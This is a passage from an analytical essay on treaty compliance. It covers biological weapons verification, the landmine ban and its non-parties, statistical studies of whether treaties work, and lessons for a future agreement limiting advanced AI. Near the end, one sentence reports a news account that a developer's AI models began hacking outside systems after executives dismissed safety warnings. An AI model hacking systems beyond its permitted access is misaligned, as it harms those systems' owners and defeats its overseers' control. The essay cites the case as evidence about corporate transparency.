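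*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the same three disputes, over trade secrets, biodefence and exports, as political reasons the talks failed. But the technology made the disputes harder to settle. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and an inspector who looks closely enough to tell which may also learn a company's methods.

The protocol's supporters, including the European Union, replied that no inspection system can prove a country innocent. They wanted to make cheating harder by forcing a violator to invent declarations that would hold up when inspectors visited. Inspectors already visited commercial chemical plants under rules that protected business secrets. Some critics suspected that the United States mainly wanted to shield its defence research. Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ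 factory from commercially available parts and copied a Soviet germ bomb. The government said the work was defensive and meant to assess what enemies could do.

Other members could have adopted the protocol without the United States but chose not to. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up without agreement.

The visits to Soviet sites partly support each side. Experts spotted suspicious equipment even though their hosts had time to prepare, which suggests that visits under the protocol would have been worthwhile. But these discoveries did not get them into the military laboratories. The United States was probably right that a state as determined as the Soviet Union could have kept a programme going under the protocol. Its own proposals, such as national criminal laws and better UN investigations of suspicious outbreaks, would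 have hindered such a state even less.

### New talks and new accusations

Members agreed in 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. Kazakhstan (2024) submitted a draft proposing an International Agency for Biological Security, with an executive council and a permanent technical staff. In 2025 the United States proposed an AI system to monitor compliance. Smithson thinks that such a system might be useful but that inspectors would still have to collect concrete evidence on site.

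The working group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but was still negotiating in August 2026. Delegates made progress that month on a body to review new science and technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and know-how, much as they had been in 2001. Compliance and verification was one of seven subjects on the agenda, and only five days of negotiation remained before the group's final report. On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the Convention still had no means of verifying compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

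The United States still says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and has raised concerns about China and Iran. In 2025 it concluded that Russia was "extensively modernizing" sites inherited from the Soviet programme, including a military institute at Sergiev Posad that once worked on smallpox and Ebola. Russia denies having a programme and makes similar accusations against the United States. Satellites can show new buildings at Sergiev Posad but not what scientists do inside them. Russia's past lies and the secrecy of its laboratories make the American charge credible, but the United States was also confident in 2002 that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, and it was wrong.

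### Is it the treaty or the weapon?

The Convention has 189 parties, and most have no known biological weapons programme. No government openly claims a right to such weapons. This record is better than the Soviet case alone would suggest. However, the absence of a known programme is weak evidence of compliance, because Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet programme until 1989.

Much of this restraint probably comes from the weapon's drawbacks. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States and Britain gave up their biological weapons before the Convention existed. Iraq's missile commander regarded his biological warheads as weapons of terror with no military use, and UNSCOM thought Iraq was years away from spreading germs effectively. Most of the states that joined the Convention also had no biological weapons to give up, so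 their compliance is very weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone.

The treaty still had some effect. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union classified its germ programme more strictly than its nuclear one because the Convention was about to make the germ programme illegal. As a result, few officers knew about the weapons, which must have made it harder to plan for their use. A government with only a mild interest in germ weapons might well decide that they were not worth this much secrecy. The Convention also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their protest in 1990.

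But the Convention did little to restrain the Soviet Union, the one superpower that badly wanted biological weapons, and may have made them more attractive to it. Yuri Kalinin, who directed the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, saw them as a cheap way to surprise the United States, and the surprise would be greater if the Americans had disarmed.

A weapon's military value can also change. Soviet commanders were losing interest in biological weapons until it appeared that genetic engineering might produce better ones, just as their government was preparing to sign the ban. An AI agreement without inspection would face this problem from the start, because governments already expect AI to become more valuable.

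## Landmines: whether a ban restrains states that never joined

The managerial and enforcement schools both try to explain why states keep their promises. Scholars who study norms (shared standards of acceptable conduct) argue that a ban can also change the conduct of states that never joined it. If enough people come to see a weapon as shameful, a government that uses it risks trouble with its allies, voters and military officers, even if it never signed the ban. An AI agreement might need this kind of influence, because some of the leading AI states may refuse to join.

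The Mine Ban Treaty is a good test of the view that a ban's norms can restrain states that never joined, since the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out. For about fifteen years the evidence mostly supported that view, but much of what has happened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is evidence against it.

### How mines became shameful

For most of the twentieth century, armies used anti-personnel mines without having to justify it. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, examines how the campaign succeeded.

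Price found that campaigners began by supplying facts that governments had not collected, such as how many people mines injured and how long minefields stayed dangerous after a war. They then tied the new demand to an old rule, which Price calls grafting. Soldiers already accepted a rule against indiscriminate attacks on civilians, and a mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Finally, campaigners reversed the burden of proof, so that governments that had never had to explain their mines now had to say in public why they needed them. Many had no good answer ready.

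Adam Bower took the argument further in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a study of the mine ban and the International Criminal Court, both of which most states supported despite objections from some great powers. States outside a treaty still have to deal with its members, which treat its rules as the standard of decent conduct. An outsider that breaks those rules has to make excuses, and its officials may come to find it easier to mostly follow the rules. Bower thinks American policy on mines moved towards the treaty in this way.

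The argument assumes that the outsider cares what others think, but it doesn't require formal punishment or the outsider's consent. An actor indifferent to its reputation will not mind the stigma, though it may mind the practical consequences. Norway, Italy and Spain, for example, had the United States remove the mines it stored on their territory. Stigma can also reach companies. In 1997 campaigners contacted 47 American firms that had made mines or parts for them, and 17, including Motorola, promised to stop, although the US government had not joined the ban.

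### Going ahead without the great powers

Governments first tried to regulate mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened its rules on marking, fencing and detecting mines, but states that relied on mines would not accept a ban. In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn argues that waiting for consensus can mean accepting only what the most reluctant states will tolerate. The same forum is now discussing autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), American and Russian opposition kept it from agreeing that November to negotiate a treaty.

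Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, went around the consensus rule. In October 1996 he hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Global Rift recounts that he ended the meeting by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no single country could block the text.

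In Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions for South Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North, and for the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines. It also wanted a delay before the main duties applied and an easier way to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

By refusing to make an exception for Korea, they kept the rule easy to understand. Parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. An exception would have encouraged India, Finland and others to ask for their own. The rule is less simple than it sounds because the drafters put the complications into the definition of a mine, as the American think tank CNAS points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines or devices that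 a soldier sets off by remote control. CNAS thinks the drafters understood that a total ban would stigmatise the weapon better than a list of exceptions.

The landmine treaty began without the countries that held most of the world's mines. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, quoted by CNAS, argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it. By that standard, the treaty's success depends on what the countries that did not join went on to do.

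The treaty accomplished a great deal among its members. Global Rift, citing Landmine Monitor 2026, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in early 2026 after about three decades of work. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Some governments would have scrapped old mines anyway, but few would have cleared so much land on a deadline without the treaty and the foreign money that came with it.

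### What the outsiders did

Non-parties changed their export practices most. At least nine of them, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, announced formal limits on exports, and the open trade has almost disappeared since the mid-1990s. Production also fell. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to, and most of those did not seem to be making any.

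The figures for stocks are just as encouraging but less reliable. The campaign's researchers estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines in 1999 and fewer than 50 million two decades later. Much of that fall may never have happened, because the early figure included an estimate of 110 million for China, which said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million. China may have destroyed most of its mines, or the first estimate may have been far too high. China's figure may also leave out mines that aircraft and artillery scatter. In 2026 the UN human rights office still put the world's stocks in the millions, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

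Mine use also declined. In the late 1990s, roughly a dozen governments were laying mines, but ten years later researchers could confirm only two, Myanmar and Russia. Some states outside the treaty also acted a little like members. Morocco has voluntarily filed the reports the treaty requires from its members, and China has often voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the ban.

The main exception came early. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan massed their armies on the border. India laid about two million mines there within months, and Pakistan laid many of its own. They removed most of them when the crisis passed. Neither country had joined the ban. Stigma had already led both to stop exporting mines, but it did not keep them from using mines when they expected a war.

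Casualties fell similarly, from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, then rose sharply with wars in Syria, Yemen, Afghanistan and elsewhere. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine clearance charity MAG, reports that 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, 10 percent more than the year before and the most since 2020. About 84 percent were civilians.

These totals are a poor guide to current mine-laying because they include victims of old mines and of other unexploded munitions. Syria's casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, after its war had largely ended, because people were going home to mined land. Myanmar's casualties do reflect new mine use. According to BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*, they rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024. They fell slightly to 1,891 in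 2025, still the most of any country.

### American policy and American conduct

Much of the evidence for the norms view comes from the United States, whose policy has changed direction repeatedly. Congress stopped mine exports in 1992. In 1994 President Clinton became the first leader to call at the United Nations for the eventual elimination of mines. He refused to sign the treaty, but said in 1998 that the country would join by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives to mines. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004 and promised to give up long-lasting mines while keeping those that destroy or deactivate themselves.

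In 2014 President Obama limited US use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula and ended production. President Trump lifted the geographic limit in January 2020, and President Biden restored it in June 2022. But in November 2024 Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, arguing that Russia was now attacking with infantry and that these mines would become inactive within weeks. Mine survivors protested that month at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to abandon Biden's limits.

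American conduct in war changed much less than the policy. The United States scattered well over 100,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, most of them anti-tank. In its later long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, it is known to have used only one anti-personnel mine munition, in Afghanistan in 2002. Neither Bush nor Trump wanted to join the treaty, yet neither is known to have used anti-personnel mines on any scale while free to do so.

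That restraint fits Bower's account. The promise to keep only mines that deactivate themselves also seems to answer the campaign's main complaint, that mines kill people long after a war. But the record since 2020 suggests that a non-party's restraint lasts only as long as each new administration chooses to keep it. The United States changed its policy with a memo, whereas leaving the treaty would have required six months' notice and a public explanation.

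### Other reasons to give up mines

The decline was due partly to stigma and partly to the end of several wars in which both sides had used mines heavily, including those in Angola in 2002 and Sri Lanka in 2009. The end of these wars would have reduced the laying of new minefields even without a treaty.

Mines had also lost much of their value to the richest armies. They slow the army that lays them as well as its enemy, and American forces relied on speed and air power. When Congress's auditors examined the use of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War, the armed services could provide no evidence that the mines had killed or injured any enemy soldiers. A 1996 study of 26 conflicts for the Red Cross concluded that anti-personnel mines had rarely had much effect on the outcome. Armies could also use cluster bombs, remote-controlled mines and, more recently, drones for some of the same tasks.

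The export limits are harder to explain this way, because buyers still wanted mines. Congress passed the American moratorium five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The moratorium's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy, worked closely with one of the groups that founded the campaign, which suggests that stigma mattered before there was any law. Still, a simple mine cost only a few dollars, so governments that gave up the trade lost little income.

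CNAS doubts that shame restrains armies once fighting begins, and argues that fear of enemy reprisal does. American restraint in Afghanistan and Iraq is a partial exception, since neither the Taliban nor Iraqi insurgents held back in return. But the United States had little need for mines in either war. The evidence is consistent with a norm that made governments give up a weapon they only slightly wanted. There is no clear case of a non-party giving up mines that it thought it needed to survive.

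### Armed groups that cannot sign

Only states can join the Mine Ban Treaty, yet rebels and militias lay many of the world's mines. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, lets these groups sign a "deed of commitment" instead. A group that signs renounces anti-personnel mines, including homemade ones that the victim sets off, and agrees to let Geneva Call check that it complies. More than fifty groups have signed, and the canton of Geneva keeps the deeds.

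Some pledges had clear results. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed a pledge in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 mines by 2019. The main rebel army in southern Sudan signed in 2001, and Sudan's government ratified the treaty two years later, when it no longer faced an opponent that openly claimed the right to use mines. When the Philippine government accused another signatory, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, of laying mines, Geneva Call sent a team to investigate, but the team could not reach a firm conclusion.

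Armed groups that hope to govern or win foreign recognition have a reason to look responsible. The groups that sign a mine ban therefore tend to be those that care most about their reputation, much as treaties attract states that find them easy to keep. The Islamic State never signed and mined whole towns. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, condemned mines as un-Islamic in 1998, but after 2001 his fighters planted thousands of bombs that exploded when someone stepped on them. In Myanmar, the army and many of the militias fighting it use mines widely. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes a Landmine Monitor researcher's estimate that almost two-thirds of the country's townships now have some mine contamination.

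### Russia and Ukraine

Russia had used mines in Chechnya and kept the largest known stock in the world, so its use of mines in Ukraine was not a sudden break with the norm against them, though the scale was new. Researchers have identified at least 13 types of Russian anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, including one that senses footsteps and explodes before anyone touches it. Almost a quarter of the country may contain mines or other unexploded munitions. In 2023, deep Russian minefields of both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines helped stop a Ukrainian offensive that Western governments had spent months equipping.

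That offensive weakened the argument that mines have little military use. Raymond Johansen, who leads the clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid, still argues in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) that anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war and harm almost only civilians. He may be right that anti-tank mines and artillery did most to slow the offensive in 2023. But the governments nearest to Russia concluded that anti-personnel mines are militarily useful.

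Ukraine joined the treaty in 2006 and destroyed part of its large Soviet stock. Its foreign ministry now argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". In UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), Landmine Monitor's researchers explained that Articles 1 and 19 rule out Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Article 1 applies under any circumstances, and Article 19 forbids reservations, which are exceptions that a state claims for itself. A ban that lapsed in wartime would not restrain armies at the only time when they lay many mines.

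Other parties objected in writing. Switzerland did so in October 2025, according to the Counter-IED Report, and the members jointly rejected Ukraine's suspension that December. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) called both the suspension and Ukraine's use of mines grave breaches. None of this changed Ukraine's position. No member proposed sanctions against Ukraine while it was fighting off an invasion, and many of the same governments were sending it weapons.

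Cambodia, like Ukraine, is a party under suspicion. During border clashes in 2025, Thailand, also a party, accused Cambodia of laying new mines that injured Thai soldiers. Cambodia, one of the most heavily mined countries in the world, denied it. Both countries evidently still thought the accusation was damaging.

### Five members leave

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in March 2025 that they would recommend withdrawing from the treaty. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland followed in April. The five countries gave formal notice between June and August, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland. They were the first to leave the treaty.

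Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires a departing state to send its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council and then wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted to keep members from leaving when they most wanted to use mines. But the rule also gives a government that fears an attack a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was still a member when it was invaded, and then had no lawful way out. Its neighbours could see this when they decided whether to leave. An AI agreement with the same rule would give worried members the same incentive to leave early.

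All five had joined when Russia seemed less dangerous. Finland did not join until 2012 because its army relied on mines to defend a long land border, and it then destroyed about a million of them. According to Norwegian People's Aid, Finland now plans to make a million more from 2028, and Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million from Polish manufacturers. Poland's purchase would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed under the treaty.

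The departing governments did not reject the norm outright. Finland says it remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims and left only because of its defence needs. Campaigners found this unconvincing, and Human Rights Watch urged other members to be "loud and clear in condemning" the withdrawals. Most members responded with regret. Several of them were NATO allies of the five and had promised to defend them, so a serious penalty was never likely.

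Norway stayed in the treaty despite also bordering Russia, though its border with Russia is much shorter and emptier than Finland's. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict. Tonga and the Marshall Islands had joined in 2025, and the three brought membership back up to 162.

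### When stigma is enough

Stigma worked best where mines were of little use, as they were to American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq. It was also easier to create because the victims were visible, and people who had lost legs to mines lobbied diplomats in person. Stigma failed most clearly in states that faced or feared invasion across a land border: India and Pakistan in 2001, then Ukraine, and then the five countries that left the treaty, all of which border Russia.

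An agreement to limit the most capable AI systems would start with none of these advantages. CNAS notes that armed forces regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, which makes them reluctant to rule out uses of it. The United States and China each fear that the other will get ahead, and this rivalry could affect them much as the Russian border affects Finland. The worst harms the agreement would be meant to prevent have not happened, so there are no survivors to testify about them. A serious accident could change that, and could also change what governments think they need, but an agreement that depended on one would already have failed to prevent some of the harm.

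Companies may be easier to shame than governments because they need customers and staff. But Motorola is a weak comparison for AI developers, because it could give up mine components with little loss, whereas advanced models are the main product of several leading developers.

Narrower bans have better prospects. In 1995 governments prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Nunn credits the ban with steering the technology away from that use. Armies could also accept it easily because they could keep lasers for measuring range and for dazzling an enemy temporarily. States might similarly give up letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, which most people would find horrifying and few generals want. But CNAS warns that an adversary probably could not see what role AI played in another country's nuclear command, and nobody can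 shame a government for a violation they cannot detect. A cap on training compute would have the same weakness.

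## What comparisons across many treaties show

The chemical, biological and landmine treaties differ in so many ways that each school can find support in them. Comparing dozens of treaties should make it easier to separate the effects of a treaty's design from those of a particular weapon or government. In August 2022 the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first attempt to pool all the statistical research of this kind.

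### Pooling the studies

The work took ten years. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They excluded treaties between only two countries and pooled results from the 82 higher-quality studies.

These studies measured outcomes as different as trade, torture and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-score, which measures how far a result lies from zero relative to its margin of error. A small effect measured with a lot of data can therefore score as high as a large effect measured with little data. This may have favoured trade treaties, because governments have kept detailed trade figures for decades.

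*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. It reports no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had two of the largest non-economic benefits: less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty studied, including an increase in child labour.

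Human rights treaties seem to make abuses worse. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them. Another possibility is that the treaties did no harm and that the governments most likely to sign were different to begin with. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated states' underlying preferences with a method devised for members of the US Congress. He concluded that such differences could probably explain the apparent harm.

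### What the enforcement result rests on

The team also looked at four optional treaty features: information sharing, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

This appears to strongly support the enforcement school, because the managerial school relies heavily on the other three features, and none of them made a measurable difference. According to the review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it had results, so it did not simply search the data until it found a pattern. But the protocol gave "naming and shaming" as one example of enforcement. Team member Mathieu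 Poirier later used a narrower definition in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, which required the prospect of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority.

The result is much weaker than it sounds, because few of the treaties provided for enforcement. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties did, as did two of the five environmental treaties. None of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security did. So outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement depends on two environmental treaties out of 33. Those two could have done better for some other reason, such as a cheap substitute for a pollutant.

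Little of the evidence can come from arms control, because the 28 treaties covered four fields and security was only one of them. None of the security treaties provided for enforcement, so the data cannot show whether penalties make arms control work. The finding on oversight is also hard to apply to weapons, because oversight includes both committees that read governments' human rights reports and inspectors who count missiles, and these are not equally hard to fool.

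The trade result is a problem for both schools. According to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, which believers in formal penalties would not expect. But a country that raises its tariffs can expect its trading partners to raise theirs, whatever the treaty provides, and Downs would count that expected reaction as enforcement. The result may therefore mean that treaties work when members can easily withhold something from a country that cheats. An AI agreement would not automatically have this advantage, because a country that breaks a limit on training loses no trade unless the others decide to cut it off.

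### Signing and socialisation

Hoffman and colleagues also found that studies measuring a treaty's effect from signing reported larger effects than those measuring it from ratification or the date it took legal force. They took this as evidence that treaties work more through socialisation, in which officials absorb shared standards while negotiating, than through the legal obligation that follows. This finding supports scholars of norms and the managerial school. Chayes and Chayes also thought that negotiating a treaty changed what governments wanted.

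Governments may sign a treaty just when they are changing their policy for other reasons. The same pattern would then appear around the time of signing even if the treaty had no effect.

The size of the negotiating forum seemed to matter too. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects appeared to shrink as the number of countries grew, although Poirier and Hoffman call this relationship only suggestive. Large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Small groups may also consist of countries that already agree, which would make their treaties look effective whatever they contained. The small group that matters most for AI includes the United States and China, which do not already agree.

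### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Nearly all of this research faces the selection problem, which political scientists have debated most thoroughly in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting it or punish them for declining, so if acceptance changes what they do, the reason is likely to be the obligation itself or what investors and other governments will think of a breach.

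The political scientist Beth Simmons published the original study in 2000, using records of up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Before any adjustment, governments that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26 percent of the years observed, and other governments did so in about 76 percent. To address selection, Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. Accepting the article still made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She argued that it constrained governments because breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation with investors.

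von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared this to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it. The IMF made the problem worse by urging governments to lift their restrictions first and accept the article afterwards. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they did so. In those years they already behaved much like countries that had signed.

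Adjusting for measurable differences between governments cannot remove the influence of unmeasured ones, such as commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore modeled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. If governments that signed more readily than their circumstances predicted also imposed fewer restrictions than predicted, some unmeasured trait probably influenced both decisions, and the model could subtract its influence. With this correction, the estimated effect of signing fell to 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost disappeared after that. Von Stein concluded that the article mainly screened governments, because joining took enough effort to deter those that did not mean to comply.

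Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that already intend to comply and still constrain them, because a government may later face a crisis in which it would have broken the rule if it had not signed. They also questioned whether improvement before signing counts against the treaty, since a government may change its policy so that it can join. Finally, they found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which made the estimates unreliable. Most of the gap between the two results, however, came from other choices, such as how each model handled the passage of time.

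Simmons and Hopkins matched each country that signed with one that did not but had a similar economy and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. They used a government's openness to foreign capital and its membership of the GATT as signs of its commitment to open markets. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories they could study. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, but the margin of error was wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points. They also acknowledged that matching assumes no important hidden difference remains within the pairs.

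Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tested these methods on artificial data with a known true effect and a hidden influence they had planted. Matching missed the true effect by between 41 and 145 percent on average, depending on the kind of data. They then reanalysed the IMF records with a model like von Stein's that made weaker assumptions about how hidden influences behave. They found that accepting the article made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely among signatories, an effect that lasted about ten years. Signing would have made restrictions 10.5 points less likely among the other countries. Those countries would have had to change more, as one would expect if the article also screened them out.

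This is probably the best estimate so far, and it is modest. A legal promise without penalties seems to restrain governments a little, but most governments that make one were already inclined to keep it. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), Simmons called the available methods for dealing with this selection effect "highly imperfect".

Simmons's 2010 review also distinguishes the burdens governments bear before joining a treaty, which screen out the insincere, from the prospect of losses after a breach, which constrains members. An AI agreement could screen governments by requiring them to open their data centres to inspectors before receiving any benefit. A government that planned to cheat might then stay out. The others would then know whom to worry about, but this would not stop that government from training a dangerous model.

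Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who gets which treatment. Simmons describes surveys in which Michael Tomz told some people that a policy would violate international law. Those people were much more likely to oppose the policy than people who weren't told. Simmons warns that survey opinions do not easily translate into pressure at elections, and a government that does not depend on voters has less reason to care about their opinions.

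### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles an AI agreement more than a rule about payments does, because it requires states to give up a source of military power. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six linked it to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

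Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to improve on these in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

The study could not measure everything that makes a government want the bomb, but its tests suggested that a missing factor would have to be very influential to reverse the result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully settle the question. Governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it, so two countries may look alike in the data when only one has a secret plan. Historians also disagree about when some programmes began and ended, and there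 are so few cases that reclassifying one or two can change a study's conclusion.

Even if the effect is real, it is unclear which part of the system produced it. Members accept international inspections, and some governments have been willing to back the treaty with sanctions or force. A country that joined reluctantly might stay non-nuclear because it feared discovery or the United States, or because its own officials came to see the promise as binding. An AI agreement that copied the promise without the inspections and the pressure could not count on the same result.

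### How often states accept oversight

States have often agreed to limit weapons without letting anyone check whether they comply. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It sorted them into four categories: outsiders verify compliance, members report on themselves, members can only consult each other, or there is no oversight. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight, making this the largest category.

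Independent verification grew quickly at the end of the Cold War, with 17 new agreements in the 1990s, but Wan and colleagues found none from the 2000s. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and it counts agreements without accounting for their importance or effectiveness. Its top category is also loose, since it includes START, under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases with no independent body involved. These mutual inspections are a useful precedent for AI, because two rivals might accept each other's inspectors more readily than they would create a new international agency.

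Wan and colleagues write that the boom in verification required mutual trust, but also that the most durable verification systems arose between adversaries who had everything to lose from undetected cheating. These explanations are hard to reconcile. The second seems more plausible for the Soviet and American treaties, because governments that trusted each other would have had less need to count missiles. It is also more encouraging for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

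Formal enforcement is rare in other fields as well. Université Laval's *Other codings of IEA design features* lists a study of 266 environmental agreements, of which 13 percent had specific enforcement mechanisms, even counting compliance committees. Statisticians therefore have few examples for testing whether enforcement works.

### What averages miss

A comparison across many countries estimates a treaty's average effect on its members, which is enough for some purposes. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept a dozen half-interested governments from starting a weapons programme, there were fewer programmes and inspectors had fewer places to search. But a treaty that persuaded nine out of ten tempted governments and failed with the tenth would look very successful on average, even if the tenth was the only one capable of causing a catastrophe.

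Determined violators are also too rare to study this way. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts one withdrawal in the treaty's first fifty years, by North Korea, and no country that built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Researchers cannot estimate from a single withdrawal which penalty or inspection would have prevented it.

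States that cheat successfully may be missing from data on treaty violations. In 1985, a researcher who relied on what governments had admitted would have classed the Soviet Union as complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was secretly violating. The error would have made the Convention look more effective than it was, and it would have been largest for the member that mattered most. AI developers can also hide training runs, so researchers studying an AI agreement could make the same mistake.

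## How the leading AI states and companies treat their commitments

Only a few governments and companies can build the most advanced AI, so their conduct is a better guide to how an AI agreement would fare than an average over many treaties. No treaty yet limits how powerful a model anyone may train, so the evidence on whether they would comply with one is indirect. These governments and companies have signed some declarations and refused others, and they have made voluntary promises that outsiders have tried to check.

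### The case that China would sign in order to cheat

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, expect China to sign an AI treaty eagerly and then break it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American companies would obey the treaty because US law would require it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so it would gain from a rule that slowed down everyone who obeyed it. Dodge and Hochberg compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Versailles treaty, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and to Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

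The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems is the most convincing part of the argument, because secrets are harder to keep in the United States. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A Chinese newspaper could hardly publish the same story about a Chinese developer if the government wanted it kept quiet.

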